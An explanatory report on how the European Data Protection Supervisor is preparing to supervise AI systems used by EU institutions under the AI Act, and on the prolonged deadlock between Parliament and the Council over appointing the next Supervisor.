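An EU agency that wants to buy software that ranks job applications must first check that the tool does nothing the AI Act prohibits. If the software also claimed to read applicants' emotions in video interviews, the ban on emotion recognition at work would probably apply, and the EDPS could act on that today as market surveillance authority.

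Using AI to rank applications is legal but high-risk under the AI Act. From December 2027 the supplier will have to assess the tool against the Act's requirements before selling it. The EDPS will not certify the tool, because its role as notified body covers only biometric systems. If the supplier is a private company, it will mainly answer to a national market surveillance authority, and the EDPS will supervise the agency that uses the tool.

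Regulation 2018/1725 already applies to the purchase. The agency needs a legal basis for processing the applications, a contract that controls what the supplier does with them, and safeguards if any data leaves the European Economic Area. It will probably have to carry out a data protection impact assessment, a written study of the risks to applicants. If a high risk remains, it must consult the EDPS before processing starts, and the EDPS will respond as a data protection authority.

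The AI Act will add a second assessment in December 2027, covering the tool's effects on all fundamental rights, including non-discrimination. The agency will have to send the result to the EDPS as market surveillance authority, tell applicants that it uses the tool, and assign trained staff to oversee it.

If the software rejects an applicant and nobody at the agency looks at her file, she could complain to the EDPS under data protection law, because Regulation 2018/1725 generally forbids institutions to make such important decisions by computer alone. If the agency had not assigned anybody to oversee the tool, she could also complain under the AI Act once its high-risk rules apply. Under data protection law, the EDPS could fine the agency up to €50,000, but only if the agency ignored an order. The maximum fine under the AI Act would be €750,000.

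The EDPS has already examined whether the Commission selected trainees for its Blue Book programme by automated means alone, and whether it had adequate safeguards. The EDPS closed that preliminary inquiry in July 2025 but then decided to audit the Commission's Traineeship Office, and carried out an on-the-spot check there.

### Preparing to supervise

The EDPS created an AI Unit on 1 October 2024. Its work includes handling complaints, auditing systems and reviewing institutions' fundamental rights assessments, according to an early 2026 vacancy notice for a senior data scientist. Applicants needed at least three years of hands-on experience with large language models, and had to be existing EU officials or have passed an EU recruitment competition.

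The office also set up a network of "AI Act correspondents", modelled on the network of data protection officers. Institutions appoint the correspondents voluntarily, and the correspondents exchange experience and warn the EDPS about new risks. Unlike data protection officers, they have no legal guarantee of independence.

With their help, the EDPS mapped potentially high-risk AI across the institutions in 2025. It found more than a hundred systems in use or under development. High-risk uses were most common in policing, migration and justice, and in employment and recruitment. Generative AI was the dominant technology. In some "hybrid" systems, member states supply the data and an EU agency runs the software. It is not yet clear how EU and national rules will apply together to these systems.

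Before the first bans took effect, the EDPS wrote to all institutions asking them to look for prohibited practices, stop any they found and report back. Wiewiórowski told Parliament in March 2026 that they had reported none. This is mildly reassuring, but the institutions were checking themselves and the mapping was also voluntary, so neither exercise can replace an inspection.

In March 2026 the office set out its plans for the next two years in a "Compass" titled *Towards trustworthy AI in the EU public administration*. Its central aim is supervision, and the EDPS still had to write the procedures for audits, complaints, incidents and fines. The other priorities are contributing to the EU's AI governance bodies, helping institutions to comply, and working with regulators abroad. The EDPS is an observer on the AI Board, where member states coordinate how they apply the Act, and a full member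 of the Board's group for market surveillance authorities.

Article 57(3) also allows the EDPS to run a regulatory "sandbox", in which institutions can develop and test AI under its guidance before putting it into service. The EDPS launched a pilot in 2025, partly to find out whether it has the staff and technical skills to run a full sandbox.

### Staff and conflicting roles

In the Compass, the EDPS counts about 80 bodies with hundreds of AI systems between them, and warns that it cannot supervise these effectively unless it gets enough staff, equipment and money. Wiewiórowski credits Parliament with helping to fund new recruits, but he also had to move people to the AI Unit from other parts of the office.

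The office's older data protection work was also growing. According to the annual report, admissible complaints nearly doubled between 2023, when there were 73, and 2025. In 2025 the office also finished ten investigations and sixteen audits, issued 31 formal opinions on legislation, including joint ones with the EDPB, and handled a record 72 requests for access to its documents. It met every performance target except the one for social media followers, but some targets were modest. For example, it aimed for five audits or visits and made six. Given the growing workload, the postponement of the high-risk rules is convenient for the EDPS as well as for the institutions it supervises.

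The EDPS also has conflicting roles, which more money would not fix. It may certify a biometric system as a notified body and later, as market surveillance authority, have to investigate whether the same system is unsafe. If it is, the EDPS may have to admit that it made a mistake. In the Compass, the EDPS acknowledges the risk of conflicts of interest and promises procedures and, "when required, functional separation" between the two tasks.

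The AI Unit wants institutions to bring it their problems early, and offers them what Wiewiórowski calls an "open, cooperative and pro-innovation approach". But an institution may be less candid if it thinks the office's data protection staff will use what it says to open an investigation. On the other hand, most of the riskiest systems process personal data, and an authority that knows both AI and data protection law should find it easier to spot when a system breaks either.

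The EDPS again answers with "functional separation", which it described as strict in its annual report. The AI Unit is organisationally independent of the data protection staff, and the office published the Compass expressly as market surveillance authority. Under Article 77, bodies that protect fundamental rights can request documents about high-risk AI from the market surveillance authority. The EDPS lists three such bodies: the European Ombudsman, the authority that oversees European political parties, and the EDPS itself. In March 2026 Wiewiórowski was considering new rules of procedure on how the two sides of his office share information, including limits based on necessity and confidentiality.

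Such rules could work well enough for staff but would be less effective for the Supervisor, who is responsible for both sides and has no deputy.

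## Why has no new Supervisor been appointed since 2024?

Wiewiórowski has stayed on since his term ended on 5 December 2024 because Parliament and the Council want different people for the next term. The Council wants to keep him, while Parliament has backed Bruno Gencarelli, an Italian official who spent 12 years managing data protection work at the Commission. The law requires the two institutions to agree, but it gives them no deadline and no way to settle a disagreement.

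### What the law requires

Under Article 53 of Regulation 2018/1725, the Commission must publish a call for candidates across the EU and draw up a public shortlist of at least three people. Candidates must have expert knowledge of data protection, and their independence must be "beyond doubt". Parliament's Committee on Civil Liberties, Justice and Home Affairs (LIBE) may hold a hearing and express a preference. Parliament and the Council then appoint one of the candidates "by common accord" for a five-year term.

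The Supervisor's term is "renewable once", so Wiewiórowski is eligible for a second term. When a term runs out, the Supervisor must "remain in office until he or she has been replaced".

If Parliament and the Council cannot agree on an ordinary EU law, a conciliation committee has a limited time to reach a compromise, and the proposal fails if it does not. Article 53 provides no such procedure for appointing the Supervisor. Neither institution can overrule the other, and the Commission cannot choose for them, so a disagreement can last indefinitely while the old Supervisor stays in office.

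### The selections of 2014 and 2019

The two previous selections also ran into trouble, both times before Parliament and the Council had a shortlist. Kroet recalls in *Denmark aims to break EU privacy chief deadlock before year's end* that in 2014 the selection panel concluded that none of the candidates had the qualities required for the job. Hustinx's second term had ended that January, and he stayed in office until Buttarelli replaced him in December.

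In 2019 the Commission closed applications on 16 May but had still not sent a shortlist by October. Finland then held the Council's presidency. According to Agence Europe's *European Data Protection Supervisor, EU Council invites Commission to present a list*, the Finnish justice minister, Anna-Maja Henriksson, wrote to the Commission on 9 October to warn that the delay could leave the institutions without a data protection supervisor.

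Wiewiórowski, the Assistant Supervisor, had been standing in as Supervisor since Buttarelli's death. *Decision (EU) 2019/2071 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) cites a transitional rule that allowed him to do so only for the rest of his own term, which ended on 5 December.

The Commission sent three names on 30 October 2019, and the remaining steps took five weeks. The Council of the EU's *Decision of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) lists them. Coreper, the committee of member states' ambassadors, heard the candidates and chose Wiewiórowski in a secret ballot on 22 November. LIBE, Parliament's civil liberties committee, held its own hearing on 25 November and also named him two days later, so there was nothing to negotiate. Parliament and the Council appointed him on 5 December, the last day of his previous term.

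In 2024 nobody faced that kind of deadline, because Wiewiórowski was now the Supervisor himself and would stay until somebody replaced him.

### The 2024 shortlist

The Commission consulted Parliament and the Council on the new vacancy notice on 10 April 2024, eight months before the Supervisor's term was due to end. Fanta, a journalist at the investigative website Follow the Money, later obtained the Commission's files on what followed (*EDPS appointment procedure*, 2025).

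In June the Commission asked the registrar of the Court of Justice, who does not work for the Commission, to chair the preselection panel. The official reporting on the selection and a member of the panel withdrew, and the Commission replaced both. It also extended the deadline for applications. The grid for filtering applicants dates from 12 September, and the emails telling the shortlisted candidates the outcome date from 7 November.

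That left less than a month. According to Kroet (2025), in *Decision on next EU privacy chief in deadlock*, the Commission was then slow to approve the shortlist. The hearings should have taken place before the term ended, but the Commission postponed them to January.

### Two votes, two winners

LIBE questioned the four candidates about security and fundamental rights, new technologies, and how they would set priorities now that the office had more to do. It then voted by secret ballot on 16 January 2025. The European Parliament's *MEPs choose Bruno Gencarelli as top candidate for EU data protection watchdog* gives the results.

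| Candidate | Background | LIBE votes |
|---|---|---|
| Bruno Gencarelli | Commission official who had run its international data flows unit | 32 |
| François Pellegrini | Computer scientist at the University of Bordeaux and former vice-president of the French data protection authority | 30 |
| Wojciech Wiewiórowski | Supervisor since 2019 | 26 |
| Anna Pouliou | Data protection officer at CERN, the particle physics laboratory | 11 |

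Wiewiórowski therefore came third in LIBE, although Kroet's *EU official should not get top privacy job, says think tank* reported that he came second. Heise's *Too critical?* reported that the centre-right European People's Party supported Gencarelli, apparently along with members further to the right. Liberals, Greens and the Left supported Pellegrini.

Coreper ranked Wiewiórowski first and Gencarelli second (Bonini, 2025, *EU Council chooses Wiewiórowski over Gencarelli for European privacy guarantor role*). Because Wiewiórowski is Polish and Poland then held the Council presidency, the member states left the negotiations to the next three presidencies, held by Denmark, Cyprus and Ireland.

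Parliament's group leaders endorsed Gencarelli in early February. Negotiators for Parliament and the Council met twice in March but did not reach an agreement. Stieffatre reports in *European Parliament and EU Council unable to agree on appointment* that Parliament voted again on 7 April and the Council on 8 April, with the same results. The two institutions tried again in early summer and failed. In November 2025 Denmark said it wanted a deal by the end of the year, but it had one month of its Council presidency left and had not arranged a meeting with Parliament.

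The rule that keeps the Supervisor in office until a successor is appointed probably makes a compromise harder. As long as the talks fail, the Council's candidate, Wiewiórowski, stays in the job, so the member states lose little by waiting. Parliament can end the deadlock by giving up its own choice, but it has little to offer the Council in return for giving him up.

Choosing a third candidate could end the deadlock, such as Pellegrini, who finished only two votes behind Gencarelli in LIBE. The Commission could also issue a new call for candidates, but it took more than six months to go from the vacancy notice to a shortlist in 2019 and about as long in 2024.

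None of this had produced an appointment by late 2026. Wiewiórowski presented his annual report to LIBE in May, and the text of his speech describes 2025 as "yet another year of this prolonged term". The EDPS called the selection "still ongoing" when it published the report, and its website still named him as Supervisor on 3 December. Ireland's presidency, the last of the three that were supposed to negotiate for the Council, ends at the end of December.

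### Can a Commission official supervise the Commission?

Critics of Gencarelli's candidacy object mainly to his having worked for the European Commission. In early 2025, a group of privacy academics and a think tank, the Centre for AI & Digital Humanism, warned the EU institutions in a letter that appointing him would violate the EDPS's "constitutionally protected complete independence". Kroet (2025) quotes the letter in *Selection process for EU privacy chief triggers complaints to ombudsman* and notes that no former Commission official has held the post.

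Three privacy experts, Farrell, Korff and Brown (2025), argued at more length that June in *Open letter to European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen* that putting an employee of one body in charge of its overseer weakens the overseer, however able and well-meaning the employee is. As they understood it, Gencarelli had become a candidate straight from a Commission post. They accepted that some countries have appointed regulators from the government departments they then had to supervise. But they thought the EDPS's constitutional role called for a stricter standard, particularly when the Commission was proposing to "simplify" data protection law and was opposing the EDPS in court.

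Gencarelli answered the point at his LIBE hearing by arguing that people can hold different roles and be fully loyal to each. He gave the example of Winston Churchill who, he said, rejected a request on becoming prime minister that he had made a few days earlier as a minister. The Commission told Computer Weekly, for its article *European Commission accused of rigging data watchdog appointment*, that it had followed its rules for selecting senior officials, that it had chosen "solely on merit", and that nobody had declared or identified a conflict of interest.

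In his favour, he led the Commission's team in the GDPR negotiations, according to Eunews, so few people can know the law better. Article 53 does not exclude Commission officials or require them to wait before applying. Wiewiórowski's candidacy raises some of the same difficulty, since he needs the votes of two institutions he supervises, although the law clearly allows for this by making the term renewable.

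Still, the Commission's reply misses the critics' main point, which was that the job Gencarelli came from was itself a conflict, not that he had hidden an interest. He also led the Commission's negotiations on the successor to Privacy Shield, an agreement on sending personal data to the United States. If an EU agency relied on that agreement to send staff records to an American supplier, he might have to judge the results of his own work. He could stand aside from such cases, but the Commission attracts more complaints than any other institution, and the Supervisor no longer has a deputy to take them over. This is a good reason to prefer somebody else, but it is less clear that it makes him legally ineligible.

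### The complaint about secrecy

Farrell and colleagues also objected that the Commission had not published its shortlisting criteria or the names of the selection panel. The files that Fanta obtained partly address this objection, since they show that the panel had a chair from outside the Commission and that a written grid existed for filtering applicants. But the Commission released the files only because a journalist asked, and redacted many of them.

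The Council was no more open. In its August 2025 reply to another request from Fanta, reproduced in the Council of the EU's *Public access to documents* (2025), it refused to release Coreper's voting figures, saying that publishing them could make an agreement less likely. It also withheld the candidates' CVs and motivation letters, citing the data protection law that the Supervisor enforces. Fanta argued in his appeal (*EDPS selection procedure*) that people who apply for a public office accept some transparency and that the Council could black out their addresses and signatures. His argument seems right, at least for the letters, in which candidates explain what they would do in the job.

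Some of the other accusations in the open letter are harder to assess. The three experts claimed that the Commission had left out a better-qualified woman and shortlisted a weaker one for appearances, and they mentioned repeated allegations of disability discrimination. They gave no names or evidence for either claim. They also said that Parliament had held its second vote by political group rather than by individual member, which they took as a sign that party interests were deciding the outcome. They wanted the Commission to publish its criteria and rerun the selection from the shortlisting stage.

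### For and against a second term

LIBE and Coreper voted in secret, so most explanations of why Wiewiórowski did well in one vote and badly in the other come from the press. heise asked whether members of Parliament had found him too critical. It pointed to his decisions on Microsoft 365 and Europol, and to his criticism of "chat control", a plan to scan private messages for child abuse material. It also mentioned his reprimand to the Commission for using sensitive personal data to target advertising for that plan. It expected Gencarelli to be easier on the Commission.

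This is an inference, and heise quoted no member of Parliament who gave it as a reason. It also fits badly with the Council's vote, because the member states wanted to keep him even though they had helped to pass the law that overrode his Europol order.

heise also reported two complaints that point the other way. Some of his staff were said to feel thwarted, and liberal and left-wing members were surprised that he had been soft on some surveillance measures, such as a new agreement to share air passengers' data with Canada. That would help to explain why their groups preferred Pellegrini. Wiewiórowski may have lost votes on the right for being too strict and on the left for not being strict enough.

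Isabelle Roccia of the IAPP gave a less personal explanation in Kroet's *Six months without a new EU privacy chief*. She thought both institutions were weighing how the next Supervisor would balance data protection against security, new technology and the Commission's focus on competitiveness.

The best argument for a second term is continuity. Wiewiórowski set up the office's AI supervision from nothing, and a successor would have to learn that job just before the rules on high-risk systems take effect in December 2027. But he has helped lead the office since 2014, first as deputy, and a second full term would extend that to well past fifteen years.

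### What the Ombudsman examined

Farrell and colleagues had asked for a reply within five working days. They got none, and they complained to the European Ombudsman on 30 June 2025. By August the Ombudsman had received two complaints about the selection, and on 28 August she opened an inquiry into the Commission.

The inquiry covered only the Commission's failure to answer a June letter about a possible conflict of interest, not the possible conflict itself or the fairness of the selection. Kroet (2025) reported in *Ombudsman opens inquiry into Commission’s silence on EU privacy chief* that the Commission had until 12 September to reply, or at least to acknowledge the letter and say when it would reply.

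On 19 December 2025 the Ombudsman opened three more cases about unanswered letters on the selection, one each against the Commission, Parliament and the Council, according to the European Ombudsman's *Search inquiries*. She closed the Parliament case on 17 February 2026 as "settled by the institution", according to her *The European Parliament's failure to reply to a letter* (2025). The cases show that the institutions were bad at answering their critics, but they are not evidence for or against the claim that the Commission rigged the shortlist.

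### Powers and harm during the delay

Wiewiórowski remains in office under Article 53, although the decision appointing him expired on 5 December 2024. The regulation does not create a caretaker role with reduced powers, so he can investigate, give orders and impose fines as before. The post is therefore not vacant, although Stieffatre called it that in *European Ombudsman opens inquiry into process of appointing European Data Protection Supervisor*.

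He has used those powers, for example to reprimand institutions and to adopt binding rules on the dismissal of data protection officers. The EDPS also answered a record number of legislative consultations in 2025. It was already handling complaints slowly before his term ended.

The evidence of harm consists mainly of warnings. In January 2026 a senior EDPS official said the choice of Supervisor mattered for the office's "stability and authority", according to *Decision on next EU data privacy watchdog head needed* (Newman, 2026). Ulrich Kelber, Germany's former data protection commissioner, wrote in October that keeping a Supervisor in office provisionally for two years damages an authority that is meant to be independent (Kelber, 2026). He was glad that German law had limited his own time as a caretaker to six months.

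A similar limit in EU law would put pressure on Parliament and the Council to agree, but if they still failed, the institutions would have no Supervisor. This could already happen if a Supervisor died in office, because there is no longer a deputy to step in.
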